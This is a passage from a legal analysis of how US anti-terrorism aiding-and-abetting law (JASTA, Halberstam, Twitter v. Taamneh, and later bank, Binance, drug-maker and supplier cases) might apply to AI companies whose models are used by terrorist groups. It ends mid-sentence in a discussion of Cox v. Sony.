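In *Boim*, Posner was asking about one known recipient, so an AI company is not necessarily reckless just because it can hardly deny a substantial probability that some of its users are terrorists. He also judged recklessness partly by how useful the activity was. Building a skyscraper may be more likely to kill someone than throwing rocks off an overpass, but only the rock-thrower is reckless. Running a useful model for the general public is much more like building the skyscraper. The company's defense would be weaker if its staff strongly suspected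 that a particular account belonged to Hamas and left it open.

Other courts have been stricter with plaintiffs. The Second Circuit held in 2013 that the defendant's act must be a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a sufficiently direct cause. It held in 2018 that providing banking services to a known terrorist group is not always itself an act of terrorism.

### What Congress added in 2016

Victims of terrorism have been able to sue others for aiding and abetting an attack since 2016, when the U.S. Congress passed the *Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act* (JASTA) over President Obama's veto. Most of the debate was about whether the families of people killed on September 11 could sue Saudi Arabia. Mentzer cites a study of the legislative history that found Congress never considered what the bill would mean for US companies doing business abroad.

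Under JASTA, victims can sue anyone who conspires with the attacker or who aids and abets the attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". A group already designated as a foreign terrorist organization must have committed, planned or authorized the attack. This probably excludes most attacks by people who merely admire a group. The Islamic State did not know that Akayed Ullah existed, so it is hard to see how it could have planned or authorized his pipe bombing, although a general call for attacks might count as authorization.

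Plaintiffs who want a lower standard than knowledge can point to two findings at the start of the act that refer to people who "knowingly or recklessly" contribute support to terrorists. Congress also declared that it wanted to give victims the "broadest possible basis" for suing. But one finding is about who should expect to face a US court, and the other is about victims' access to the courts. The provision that creates liability says only "knowingly". Findings can help a court interpret an unclear provision, but they are a weak reason to add a word that Congress left out.

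Congress's findings matter mainly because they name a single decision, *Halberstam v. Welch*, as the "proper legal framework" for aiding claims. That case was about a burglar in Washington.

### The burglar's companion

Linda Hamilton lived for five years with Bernard Welch, who grew rich without a job. According to Parr (2024), *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies*, he went out most evenings for about four hours and came back with things to sell. Hamilton kept the books, deposited the buyers' checks in her own name and falsified tax records. On December 5, 1980, Welch shot and killed Michael Halberstam while burgling Halberstam's home. Hamilton was not there, and Welch had not told her he planned to burgle the house.

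Halberstam's widow sued Hamilton and won. On appeal, Judge Patricia Wald wrote for a panel that included Robert Bork and the future justice Antonin Scalia, and upheld the judgment. She set out three requirements for aiding and abetting:

1. Someone the defendant helped must have injured the victim by doing something wrongful.
2. While helping, the defendant must have been "generally aware" of playing a part in some wider unlawful scheme.
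3. The defendant must "knowingly and substantially" assist the main wrong.

A court decides whether help is substantial by looking at the kind of act assisted, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind and how long the help lasted.

The court found that Hamilton knew "something illegal was afoot". She did not have to know that it was burglary or that Welch would kill someone. She only had to know that he was committing some kind of property crime at night, because violence is a foreseeable risk of such crime. Her five years as what the court called his "banker, bookkeeper, recordkeeper, and secretary" far outweighed her absence from the house. The court also inferred from her long, knowing help that she wanted the business to succeed.

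This is awkward to apply to a company with a billion customers, and courts struggled with it after 2016. They agreed that general awareness requires more than section 2339B does. At the argument in *Taamneh*, Justice Kagan gave the example of a person who helps Hamas build hospitals, who is guilty of material support but not liable for aiding an attack. But several courts read the word "knowingly" to require almost nothing. The Second Circuit asked only whether the defendant had helped "innocently or inadvertently". Since companies rarely provide their services by accident, a victim who could prove general awareness had usually proved knowledge too.

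### The Reina nightclub

Early on New Year's Day 2017, a gunman trained by the Islamic State killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The group claimed responsibility the next day. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under JASTA.

The families alleged that the companies had known for years, from news reports, complaints, legal warnings and congressional hearings, that the Islamic State was using their platforms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda. They said the companies still failed to remove many of the posts, made money from advertising and used recommendation algorithms that brought the group's material to new viewers. They also said Google had approved some of the group's YouTube videos for advertising and shared the revenue. The families conceded that the companies did not intend to help terrorism. They did not allege that the gunman had used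 any of the platforms, or that the group had used them to plan the attack.

The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2021. It treated the Islamic State's whole campaign of terrorism, not just the Reina attack, as the wrong the companies had assisted. It reasoned that their help was knowing because they had been aware of the group's use of their platforms for years and "refused to take meaningful steps to prevent that use".

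The companies did not dispute general awareness in the Supreme Court, so the Court had to decide only whether they had knowingly given substantial assistance. All nine justices held that the families had not alleged facts that would show they had. Because the case ended at this early stage, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

### Why the platforms won

Justice Thomas wrote for the Court that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Courts should use the requirements and factors in *Halberstam* to decide whether the defendant shares enough of the blame to be held liable for someone else's act, rather than treat them as a checklist.

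The platforms won partly because the families mostly complained about a failure to act. The Court saw nothing culpable in building a platform, and said that afterwards the companies "at most allegedly stood back and watched". The law seldom treats a person as an accomplice for failing to stop a crime. At oral argument, Justice Kagan had suggested reframing the complaint so that the wrong was providing the platform rather than policing it badly, but the Court did not adopt her version. It said the families might have had a better argument if a separate legal duty had required the companies to remove the posts, but they had not identified one.

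This part of the reasoning is the least certain to protect an AI company. A social network hosts posts that the Islamic State writes, but a chatbot writes the answer itself, and a court may treat that answer as the company's own act.

The companies had also treated the Islamic State like any other user. Anyone could open an account, and the algorithms matched any content with users likely to watch it. Parr notes that the Court looked for "special treatment or words of encouragement" and found neither. This reasoning helps an AI company that gives every user the same model.

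Finally, the companies' help was only distantly connected to the nightclub attack. The families argued that assisting the group was enough, while the companies argued for a strict nexus between their help and the attack. The Court rejected both positions. A victim must show more than that the defendant helped a terrorist organization in general, but does not have to show that the defendant knew when or where the attack would take place. In the official record, published by Hendrix (2023) as *Transcript*, Twitter's lawyer, Seth Waxman, gave the example of someone who taught the September 11 hijackers to fly. That person would not have needed to know their targets, but would have needed to know that they meant to use the lessons in an attack.

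In rare cases, a person's help can be so systematic that it assists every crime an enterprise commits. The Court put Hamilton's bookkeeping in this category, but not the platforms' services.

The justices also criticised the Ninth Circuit for treating knowing assistance as a "carbon copy" of general awareness. A defendant can be generally aware that the Islamic State uses its service without knowing that it is helping with an attack. The Court reasoned that if awareness were enough, any communications company would be liable whenever it knew that criminals were using its service and did not stop them.

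The Court also sent *Gonzalez v. Google*, a companion case over another Islamic State attack, back to the lower court. The justices had taken it to decide how far section 230, the statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers recommendations. They left that question undecided because, after *Taamneh*, the claim looked likely to fail regardless of section 230.

### Trading knowledge against help

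Under *Taamneh*, courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, "with a lesser showing of one demanding a greater showing of the other". If the help was minor, victims need stronger evidence of the defendant's mental state. If the help was "direct and extraordinary", a court can more easily infer that the defendant meant to take part.

Suppose two AI companies each know that a customer is an Islamic State unit, but not what it is planning. One leaves the unit's ordinary chatbot account open, and the unit uses it to translate news. The other has engineers spend six months adapting a model to the unit's drones. One of the drones then kills an American tourist. The victim's family has a strong case against the second company, because a court can infer from the engineers' work that the company knew what the drones were for. To win against the first company, the family would need other evidence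 that it consciously helped the attack, such as a manager's email saying so. They would also have to explain how translating news contributed to the attack.

A provider's knowledge can affect whether it is liable even when the help it gave is the same. Suppose a user asks a public chatbot about a nightclub's exits and busiest nights, and a week later he attacks the club for the Islamic State. If nobody at the company had read the conversation or heard of the user, a claim by a victim's family would almost certainly fail. The claim would be stronger if the Istanbul police had warned the company that this user seemed to be planning an attack, and staff had decided to leave the account alone. Waxman conceded, in Hendrix's transcript, that a court could fairly have assumed "culpable knowledge" if Twitter had ignored a warning like that. The family would still have to show that the chatbot's answers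 were substantial help, which might be hard if the same facts were on the club's website.

The more remote the help is from the attack, the more the Court expects victims to show "intentional aid that substantially furthered the tort".

It is unclear whether strong help lowers the mental state that the law requires or only makes it easier to prove. The Court wrote of a "lesser showing of scienter" (guilty knowledge), which Mentzer points out could mean either. The second reading is better because the Court mostly described what a judge may *infer* from strong help, and the statute requires knowledge however strong the help is. A company that spent six months working on the unit's drones could not be liable as an aider if it honestly believed that its customer was a farm.

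### What the Court left open

The justices were careful not to decide more than they had to. Justice Jackson wrote separately that the decision was "narrow in important respects" and that its principles might not carry over to other contexts. The Court left several questions for later cases:

- *Unusual or dangerous help.* The Court could not "rule out the possibility" that a company would be liable if it provided routine services in an unusual way, or sold a terrorist group something dangerous.
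- *Selective help.* Special treatment would have made the families' case stronger, but the Court did not say how much of it would be enough.
- *A duty to act.* Some other law might require a company to remove terrorists from its service. The Court accepted that such duties may exist, but doubted that breaching one would have been enough in this case.
- *Payments.* The claim about Google's revenue sharing failed because the families had not alleged how much money the Islamic State received. The Court did not say what sum would have been substantial.

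The Court also never answered the first question Thomas asked at oral argument. He asked whether it could be aiding and abetting to lend a gun to a friend who was a mugger, a murderer and a burglar, "not knowing and not wanting to know" what the gun was for.

Waxman first answered no, because the lender would lack general awareness. He compared the loan to cutting a padlock for a neighbour who then steals sheep. Thomas objected that a person can have many innocent reasons for opening a gate, and Chief Justice Roberts pressed Waxman for a yes or no. Waxman then changed his position, saying that a jury could probably infer that the lender knew he was assisting a crime, and that the claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss.

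Waxman's second answer is better, because a person who lends a gun to a known murderer and avoids asking about it looks willfully blind, which would count as knowledge. But in *Rosemond v. United States*, a 2014 criminal case, the Supreme Court declined to answer the very similar question of whether a gun dealer aids a crime by selling to a criminal, "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used".

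Two other hypotheticals show how unsure the lawyers were about ordinary services. Kagan asked whether a bank would be liable if it knew that Osama bin Laden was a customer using his account for terrorism. Edwin Kneedler, arguing for the US government, said yes. Justice Alito then asked about a phone company that had been told a gangster was using his phone for mob business. "Perhaps not. Probably not," Kneedler replied. Alito was surprised, understandably, since in both cases the company knows who the customer is and what he is doing. Kneedler explained that courts have to make a "societal" judgment about whom to hold responsible.

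An AI company that learns that one of its users is planning an attack falls somewhere between bin Laden's bank and the gangster's phone company, and the Court did not say in *Taamneh* which it resembles more.

### Three tests in one opinion

The main criticism of *Taamneh* is that it draws on precedents that require different mental states. Mentzer finds three tests in the opinion: knowledge, purpose, and something in between that he calls intent to facilitate.

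Two criminal cases show the difference between knowledge and purpose. In *Backun v. United States* (1940), a man sold stolen goods to a buyer he knew would resell them in another state. The Fourth Circuit upheld his conviction for aiding their transport across state lines, because a seller who knows what a buyer will do cannot "wash his hands" of it. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), a man sold counterfeit bills to a buyer who resold them. The Second Circuit reversed his conviction for aiding the next buyer's possession of them, although the government argued that he knew the bills would be resold. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an aider must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

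*Taamneh* repeats Hand's formula with approval, but it also relies on civil cases in which knowledge was enough, and it applies JASTA, which says "knowingly". Near the end, the Court concluded that the families had not alleged that the companies "intentionally provided any substantial aid", which is a different requirement from JASTA's.

Mentzer uses a hypothetical case to show how liability depends on the mental state the law requires. A telecommunications company sells devices to a firm that belongs to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Guard tells the company that some of them are for a "foreign disruption", which turns out to be a terrorist attack. If the law requires only knowledge, the company is probably liable. If it requires purpose, the company is probably not liable, because it only wanted to make a sale. If it requires intent to facilitate, victims must show that the company was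 more than indifferent to how the Guard would use the devices, but not that it wanted anyone to die.

The Court's defenders can reply that it meant to avoid a single formula. The justices wrote that aiding and abetting does not lend itself to "crisp, bright-line distinctions", and the trade-off between knowledge and help explains many of the older cases. Even before *Taamneh*, some courts accepted knowledge without intent when the crime was more serious. In 1985 the Seventh Circuit reasoned that a shopkeeper who sells dresses to prostitutes aids prostitution only if that is the aim, but that for someone who sells a gun to a buyer intent on murder, knowing the buyer's plan is enough. The platforms would probably have won under any of the three tests, so the Court did not need to choose.

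That reply works for easy cases, but it is much less help to a company that knows what one customer is planning, gives him only ordinary service, and does not care what happens. That company would probably be liable if the law required only knowledge but would win if it required purpose, and victims could seek triple damages. Some scholars, including Mentzer, want courts to turn the trade-off into a formal sliding scale.

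Within months, trial judges disagreed about how to read *Taamneh*. In October 2023 one judge in New York asked whether a bank had the "specific intent" to help its customer make more of a chemical used in bombs. In December another judge of the same court held that the decision had not changed the law, and kept the old rule that help counts as knowing unless it is innocent or inadvertent.

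## How have courts treated banks, an exchange and drug makers since Taamneh?

The platforms in *Taamneh* had billions of users and treated them all alike. Banks know their customers much better. They check who is opening an account and record every payment, and the government sometimes tells them that a customer is dangerous. AI companies are somewhere in between. They may have only an email address for a free chatbot user, but they often store that person's conversations, and they have contracts and billing records for business customers. The later cases about banks, a cryptocurrency exchange and drug makers are therefore a better guide than *Taamneh* for a company that knows something about a particular customer.

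All the rulings below came early in the cases, when judges must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and no court in these cases has decided whether they are.

### Fertilizer and roadside bombs

In January 2013 Lieutenant General Michael Barbero, who led the Pentagon's work against homemade bombs, met senior executives of the British bank Standard Chartered in New York. According to the victims who later sued, he told them that two of the bank's customers, related Pakistani companies, made the fertilizer in the bombs that caused about 80 percent of American bomb casualties in Afghanistan. The companies had refused to help stop smugglers or to add a color or smell to the fertilizer, even at US expense. Barbero said they could not supply it on that scale without the bank's foreign-exchange and export services. He urged the bank to drop them, but it kept them as customers.

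Americans wounded in Afghanistan between 2011 and 2016, and the families of those who died, sued Standard Chartered, Deutsche Bank and Danske Bank under JASTA. They lost in the Second Circuit in *Wildman et al. v. Deutsche Bank et al* (2025), which lawyers usually call *Ashley*.

Judge Richard Wesley, writing for the court, agreed that after the meeting Standard Chartered was generally aware of its indirect role in the bombings. But *Taamneh* requires more, and he saw no sign that the bank was trying to help the bombers. It gave the fertilizer companies the same ordinary services as before, supporting a legal business that sold to millions of Pakistani farmers. Only about one percent of the fertilizer reached insurgents. Because the help was so remote, the victims needed to show that the bank wanted the bombings to succeed. Wesley thought its refusal to stop the services showed only indifference.

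He also explained that the claim would have been much stronger if Standard Chartered had routinely cut off customers when the US military asked but refused to cut off these two. A court could then more easily infer that the bank was giving them special treatment.

This exception could matter a lot to AI companies, since they generally have rules for banning dangerous users. Suppose the FBI warns a company that one of its business customers is a front for Hezbollah. The company normally closes accounts after such warnings, but it keeps this one because the customer pays $20 million a year. A court could see that as special treatment. A company that ignored every warning would be in a better position under JASTA, although its staff would risk prison under section 2339B.

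Wesley's reasoning is weakest where it treats the bank almost as a bystander. Standard Chartered kept providing its services until at least 2016, and each new transaction was something it did, not something it failed to prevent. His point about distance is stronger, because the bank served a manufacturer whose product went through dealers and smugglers before it reached the bomb makers. A chatbot that answered a bomb maker's own question would have no such chain in between.

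### Laundered money

The victims in *Ashley* also accused the three banks of laundering money for the insurgents, an alliance of al-Qaeda, the Taliban and the Haqqani Network. They alleged that Deutsche Bank's head equities trader in Moscow set up "mirror trades" for Russian criminals. One company bought Russian shares for rubles while another, secretly under the same owner, sold the same number of the same shares for dollars, leaving the owner with dollars abroad. The insurgents allegedly used the scheme to convert their opium earnings. Danske Bank's Estonian branch handled more than $233 billion in suspicious transactions, of which the victims linked $720,000 to a front company for Altaf Khanani, a Pakistani money launderer.

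The victims made more specific allegations about Standard Chartered. They said it processed dollar payments for two of Khanani's front companies in the Emirates. They also said that, during an audit in 2012 and 2013, a senior compliance employee in Dubai learned of payments for at least one of these companies and learned that Khanani was suspected of laundering money for anti-American terrorists. The victims estimated that the bank helped him move at least $5.35 million to terrorists between 2009 and 2016.

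The plaintiffs argued that money is fungible, so some of what the banks laundered must have paid for attacks. The Supreme Court had relied on fungibility in *Holder* to uphold the ban on material support. But Wesley held that this reasoning doesn't work for JASTA, because it would make anyone who broke section 2339B liable for a group's attacks as well. He accepted that some of the money probably reached the insurgents, but the banks were dealing with launderers who served many criminals, and nothing suggested that they ran these schemes to help the insurgents.

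Wesley contrasted this with *Kaplan v. Lebanese Canadian Bank*, in which the same court let a claim over Hezbollah's money go ahead in 2021. A United Nations report had described one of the bank's customers as a money-laundering gang linked to Hezbollah, and Hezbollah officials had publicly described certain customers as integral parts of the organization. The bank dismissed the report as propaganda and raised the gang's credit limits. It also excused some customers from disclosing the source of large cash deposits. So laundering can support a JASTA claim, but the claim is much stronger if the customers are close to the terrorists and the bank bends its rules for them.

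The remaining claim, about tax fraud, failed even on general awareness. Samir Azizi, a teenager who worked for the insurgents, bought phones in the United States, shipped them through Europe to Afghanistan and fraudulently claimed tax refunds. The victims argued that the banks should have noticed that Azizi, a young Afghan with no visible income, fitted the profile of a terrorist fundraiser. Wesley replied that such red flags made a link to terrorism possible but not plausible. Compliance staff had raised concerns about tax fraud, but not about Azizi. Similarly, it would probably not be enough under JASTA for an AI company to know that a user's questions resemble those of past attackers, unless something else connected that user to a terrorist group.

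### Two suits against Binance

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, has won and lost in the same Manhattan courthouse. In 2023 it pleaded guilty to US charges of breaking sanctions and failing to keep adequate controls on money laundering. The issue in the two suits is whether those failures make it responsible for particular attacks.

Judith Raanan, whom Hamas took hostage with her daughter on October 7, 2023, is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against the crypto exchange Binance. She and relatives of people murdered that day argue that Binance contributed to the attack by providing financial services to Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge rules crypto lawsuit seeking billions for Oct. 7 victims*. In February 2025 Judge John Koeltl refused to dismiss their aiding-and-abetting claims, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Crypto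 Platform Faces Anti-Terrorism Act Claims* (2025).

Binance's lawyers had relied on *Taamneh*, arguing that the plaintiffs had to allege preferential treatment and that Binance had treated the suspect accounts like all the others. According to the plaintiffs' law firm, Seiden Law, Koeltl called this argument "on one level, somewhat breathtaking". He found it plausible that Binance and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, had consciously and culpably taken part in the groups' wrongdoing. Inner City Press (2025), a court-reporting site, reported that in April he refused to reconsider or to let Binance appeal early.

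In the second suit, 535 victims and relatives sued Binance over 64 attacks between 2016 and July 2024 by groups that included Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran's Revolutionary Guard, Payment Expert (2026) reported. Unlike the first suit, it was dismissed, on March 6, 2026. Judge Jeannette Vargas held that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that Binance knowingly gave substantial help to the specific attacks, according to NewsBTC, a cryptocurrency news site.

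The claims about Hamas and Islamic Jihad were a closer call. The plaintiffs alleged that wallets tied to both groups had moved funds through Binance, and that Binance knew Hamas was using the exchange. But they also had to link that money to the attacks that injured them. They couldn't do that by arguing that money is fungible, because *Ashley* had rejected that argument eight months earlier and Vargas was bound by that ruling.

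The change in the law seems to be the main reason for the different outcomes. Freshfields describes the allegations as "substantively identical" and reports that Vargas pointed out that Koeltl had ruled before *Ashley*. The Raanan plaintiffs should also find it easier to show a link, because they are suing over one day's attack, while the 535 plaintiffs had to connect Binance to 64 attacks by several groups over eight years.

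Binance (2026) called the ruling a "decisive legal dismissal", but Vargas gave the plaintiffs 60 days to file a new complaint. A federal court in Alabama dismissed another suit days later, according to Binance. But on the same day as Koeltl's ruling, a judge in the same court refused to dismiss similar claims against Habib Bank. The law firm King & Spalding warns that suits could multiply now that the US has designated drug cartels as terrorist organizations, because cartels harm many more Americans than traditional terrorist groups do. Courts dismissed earlier suits over cartel violence because the cartels had not yet been designated. The designations would also allow claims against an AI company whose model helped a cartel with a cross-border attack.

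### Bribes to a ministry

After the US invaded Iraq in 2003, followers of the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr took over the country's Ministry of Health. Sadr's militia, Jaysh al-Mahdi, used the ministry as a base and its ambulances to move death squads around Baghdad, and probably killed more than 500 Americans. Hundreds of victims and relatives accuse units of AstraZeneca, Pfizer, Roche, Johnson & Johnson and other medical companies of paying the militia for contracts between 2004 and 2013. The suit meets JASTA's requirement of a designated group because the plaintiffs say Hezbollah planned and authorized the attacks.

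The companies allegedly paid cash "commissions", typically 20 percent of a contract's price, and sent free goods with each order. Nobody expected to find these goods in the ministry's inventory. The militia, which some US officials called "The Pill Army", could hand them out to its fighters or sell them on the black market. Pfizer allegedly supplied $3.7 million worth of a hemophilia drug this way in 2006.

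The plaintiffs also describe how the companies would have known where their payments went. They say the companies' local agents had to sign contracts in person at the ministry, where they walked past armed fighters and propaganda posters. According to a 2006 State Department report, the militia openly controlled the ministry and funded its operations with diverted medicines. Major news outlets covered this, and the companies had security teams whose job was to follow such reports.

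The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had allowed the suit in 2022, but the Supreme Court told it to think again in light of *Taamneh*. In January 2026 it reached the same result. Pillard (2026), in *Joshua Atchley, et al. v. AstraZeneca UK Limited, et al*, wrote for the court and drew a test from *Taamneh* with two variables:

- *Nexus* is how closely the defendant's help relates to the attacks that injured the plaintiffs.
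- *Culpability* combines how substantial the help was with how much the defendant knew or intended about the harm.

The weaker the nexus between the defendant's help and the attack, the more culpable the defendant must be. At a minimum, the defendant must have known that its help would be used for more terrorism or would make more terrorism materially more likely. Knowing that the help was going to a terrorist organization is not enough. But the defendant does not have to want the attacks to succeed, because JASTA uses the word "knowingly" and does not mention purpose.

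The companies argued that the plaintiffs had to trace a specific bribe to the weapons used in a specific attack. Pillard rejected this because *Taamneh* does not require so strict a link, and money often can't be traced that way. The plaintiffs were suing only over attacks on Americans in Iraq from 2005 to 2009, most of them in Baghdad, where the companies signed the contracts. She thought these attacks were the "virtually inevitable" result of paying the militia at that time and place.

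She conceded that the nexus was somewhat indirect, so the plaintiffs needed strong evidence of culpability. They had it because the companies' help was so unusual. The companies had negotiated with the ministry individually and arranged illegal payments, whereas Twitter had only let the Islamic State open accounts like any other user.

The companies give a very different account in AstraZeneca's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, their request for Supreme Court review. They say they supplied medicine to a real health ministry with the encouragement of the US government, which itself spent at least $866 million on Iraqi healthcare. They describe the free goods as discounts and note that the plaintiffs themselves called the commissions "standard practice" in the ministry's large contracts. By their account, they wanted market share, and militia members inside the ministry stole from it.

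If a jury believed this, the inference from unusual conduct would be weaker, because a company that pays what every supplier pays is not singling out a militia for help. But a common practice can still be illegal, and Pillard observed that nobody had argued the bribes were lawful.

AI companies are unlikely to bribe a militia, but some may offer free computing credits or custom engineering to win a government contract. If a militia controls the agency and the sales team knows that the militia is using the credits or engineering in its attacks, the company would look a lot like the drug makers. If it sold the same agency a standard subscription at the normal price, it would look more like Standard Chartered.

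### The decisions side by side

| Claim | What the defendant allegedly knew | How selective the help was | How close it was to the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ashley*, fertilizer | A general had said that the customers' product was in the bombs | Ordinary services, unchanged after the warning | Several steps away, through a manufacturer and smugglers | Dismissed |
| *Ashley*, laundering | Customers were criminals; one Standard Chartered employee knew of suspected terrorist links | Illegal, but not designed for the insurgents | Unknown share of the money reached them | Dismissed |
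| Binance, 535 plaintiffs | Hamas was using the exchange | Much the same service as other users had | No adequate link to the 64 attacks | Dismissed, with leave to amend |
| Binance, Raanan | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | One attack, by groups that allegedly used the exchange | Goes ahead |
| *Atchley*, drug makers | The militia ran the ministry and paid for attacks with the bribes | Individually negotiated bribes and free goods | Paid to the militia in the city and years of most attacks | Goes ahead |

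Knowledge alone did not decide these cases. Standard Chartered had the more direct warning, from a general in person, while the drug makers allegedly learned what they knew from their agents and the news. But the drug makers were in more legal trouble because they dealt directly with the militia and gave it something that an ordinary customer would not get.

### Do the two circuits disagree?

In AstraZeneca's petition, the companies say they would have won in New York and that the Second and D.C. Circuits disagree about both nexus and intent. They also complain that Pillard's opinion never mentions *Ashley*, although they sent the court a letter about it.

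The two courts' rulings on nexus are consistent because the judges were answering different questions. Wesley asked whether money that passed through a launderer could count as help for the attacks, and answered no, refusing to rely on the fungibility of money. In Pillard's case, the militia already had the money, and the question was whether the plaintiffs had to show which weapons it bought. Pillard answered no, quoting the Supreme Court's line that "money is fungible" to explain why they did not have to trace each dollar.

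Some disagreement remains over how closely the help must be tied to the attacks. Wesley required either a concrete link to the attacks or help so pervasive that it supported everything the group did. The companies argue that Pillard let the plaintiffs proceed without showing either by treating years of attacks across Iraq as one limited set, even though *Ashley* also involved about six years of attacks in one country.

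The companies overstate the conflict over intent when they say that the Second Circuit always requires a defendant to want to further terrorism. Wesley did quote an older decision requiring "intent to further" terrorist activities for a JASTA claim, but he also noted that the court had said in *Kaplan* that a lack of proof of intent "is not fatal". He required a desire to help the bombers only because the bank's help was peripheral, and Pillard's test makes the same trade-off. Still, a trial judge in New York could easily read *Ashley* the companies' way.

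The facts explain most of the difference. The drug makers' case looks like *Kaplan*, so it might well have survived in New York too. The fertilizer claim would probably have failed in Washington, because the bank did nothing unusual for its customers.

The choice of court is more likely to matter for Standard Chartered's dealings with Khanani, because the service was allegedly illegal and a senior employee knew why Khanani was under suspicion. It could also matter for Binance. The money was allegedly in the terrorist groups' own wallets, and Freshfields notes an allegation that the exchange also helped illicit users get around sanctions. A judge in Washington might see that as routine service provided "in an unusual way", the Supreme Court's phrase in *Taamneh* for conduct that could create liability.

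Victims often have some choice about where to sue, because the ATA allows a case wherever any plaintiff or defendant lives. By the companies' count, plaintiffs have filed more than 75 percent of ATA suits since 2021 in these two circuits. The family of an American killed by a group that used a chatbot would have good reason to prefer Washington.

The Supreme Court may settle the matter. The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case in April 2026, and in August the companies asked the justices to review it. On November 9 the justices asked Solicitor General D. John Sauer, the government's top Supreme Court lawyer, for his views, according to Claims Journal's *Terror Suit Against Drugmakers Draws US Supreme Court Inquiry* (2026). The Court normally waits for the government's brief, which has no fixed deadline, before deciding whether to take a case.

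The government has already made arguments that help both sides. At the *Taamneh* argument, its lawyer cited the drug makers' alleged conduct as an example of companies bending the rules. In 2024, it told the Court that an attack's foreseeability is not enough to create a nexus.

A win for the companies would probably protect an AI provider if it did not want an attack to succeed and victims could not connect its help to that attack. That protection would cover much of what a chatbot does for a terrorist group, such as translating sermons or keeping accounts. It would be weaker if the provider's stored conversations showed the attacker asking about the target. A bank's records rarely show what a payment was for, but a chat log often shows exactly what help the user wanted.

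## Is knowing that customers break the law enough to make a supplier liable?

Outside terrorism law, knowing that customers break the law is usually not enough to make a supplier liable. Courts have long let merchants sell ordinary goods to the public even when they know that some buyers will misuse them. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for three companies whose products allegedly reached gun traffickers, music pirates and the Chinese police. In the first two cases, the Court found that knowing customers broke the law was not enough. In the third, it rejected the claim for a different reason and left that question open.

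### Guns for the cartels

Mexico has one gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year. Its government says up to 90 percent of the guns recovered at Mexican crime scenes came from the United States. In 2021 it sued seven American manufacturers, including Smith & Wesson, Glock and Colt, for failing to take reasonable care to keep their guns from traffickers.

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a federal statute, bars most suits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Proving negligence is therefore not enough, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) points out. The statute makes an exception for companies that cause the harm by knowingly breaking a law on gun sales. Mexico tried to use this exception by arguing that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by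 dealers.

Mexico alleged that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, and that they refused to impose controls such as a ban on bulk sales. It also alleged that they designed guns to appeal to cartels. Colt, for example, sells a pistol bearing the image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the gun manufacturers Mexico had sued. Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, had "little doubt" that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But she applied Learned Hand's test, under which an aider must want the crime to succeed, and found that Mexico had alleged only indifference.

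Mexico's case failed partly because it did not identify a single illegal sale that a manufacturer had helped with. It accused a whole industry of helping unnamed dealers, and the Court requires help that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable", a phrase from *Taamneh*, for a charge that broad. Mexico also failed to show that the manufacturers knew which dealers broke the law. Manufacturers sell to distributors, who sell to dealers, and US agencies only sporadically tell manufacturers which dealer sold a gun found in Mexico. Mexico cited a newspaper's list of 12 dealers, but according to the article, they might be on it because of their location or sales volume.

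Kagan added that even if the manufacturers had known those dealers' names, it was "far from clear" that selling to them on the same terms as to everyone else could ever count as aiding. She treated the lack of controls as a mere failure to act. The gun designs did not help Mexico's case either, because lawful buyers like the same guns.

The decision helps an AI developer whose model reaches users through another company's product, because that developer is also a step or two away from the wrongdoer. It helps less if a company runs its own chatbot and stores the conversations, since that company deals with the user directly. No statute like the gun law protects AI companies, so the families suing OpenAI can claim that it was careless, which Mexico could not do.

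### Three hundred times the usual morphine

Kagan contrasted the gun manufacturers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court upheld in 1943. The pharmacy sold morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, or 300 to 360 times as much morphine.

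The Bureau of Narcotics had warned Direct Sales that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. But Kagan put most weight on the pharmacy's efforts to sell more. It gave Tate special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. In the words of the 1943 opinion, it had joined "both mind and hand" with him.

Suppose an AI company's staff learn that a business customer is using its model to write recruitment messages for a violent gang. If the company keeps charging the list price, it can argue that it is no worse than a gun manufacturer, although it knows who the wrongdoer is. If an account manager then offers the customer a discount for doubling its usage, the company looks much more like Direct Sales.

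(If the gang is a designated group, the staff could go to prison under section 2339B in either case.)

### 163,148 notices

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, a firm whose software traces illegal copying to the internet connection used. In about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection used to infringe copyright.

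Cox responded with warnings and temporary suspensions, and a subscriber who drew 13 notices could lose service. But in that period it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also cited employees who did not want to act on the notices because subscribers brought in revenue. Cox said its system had stopped 98 percent of the infringement identified. The music companies sued over 10,017 works, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, or almost $100,000 per work. The Fourth Circuit ordered the damages recalculated, but agreed that Cox was liable because it had kept serving people it knew were infringing.

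In March 2026 the justices unanimously reversed that judgment in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. Copyright owners can prove this intent in only two ways:

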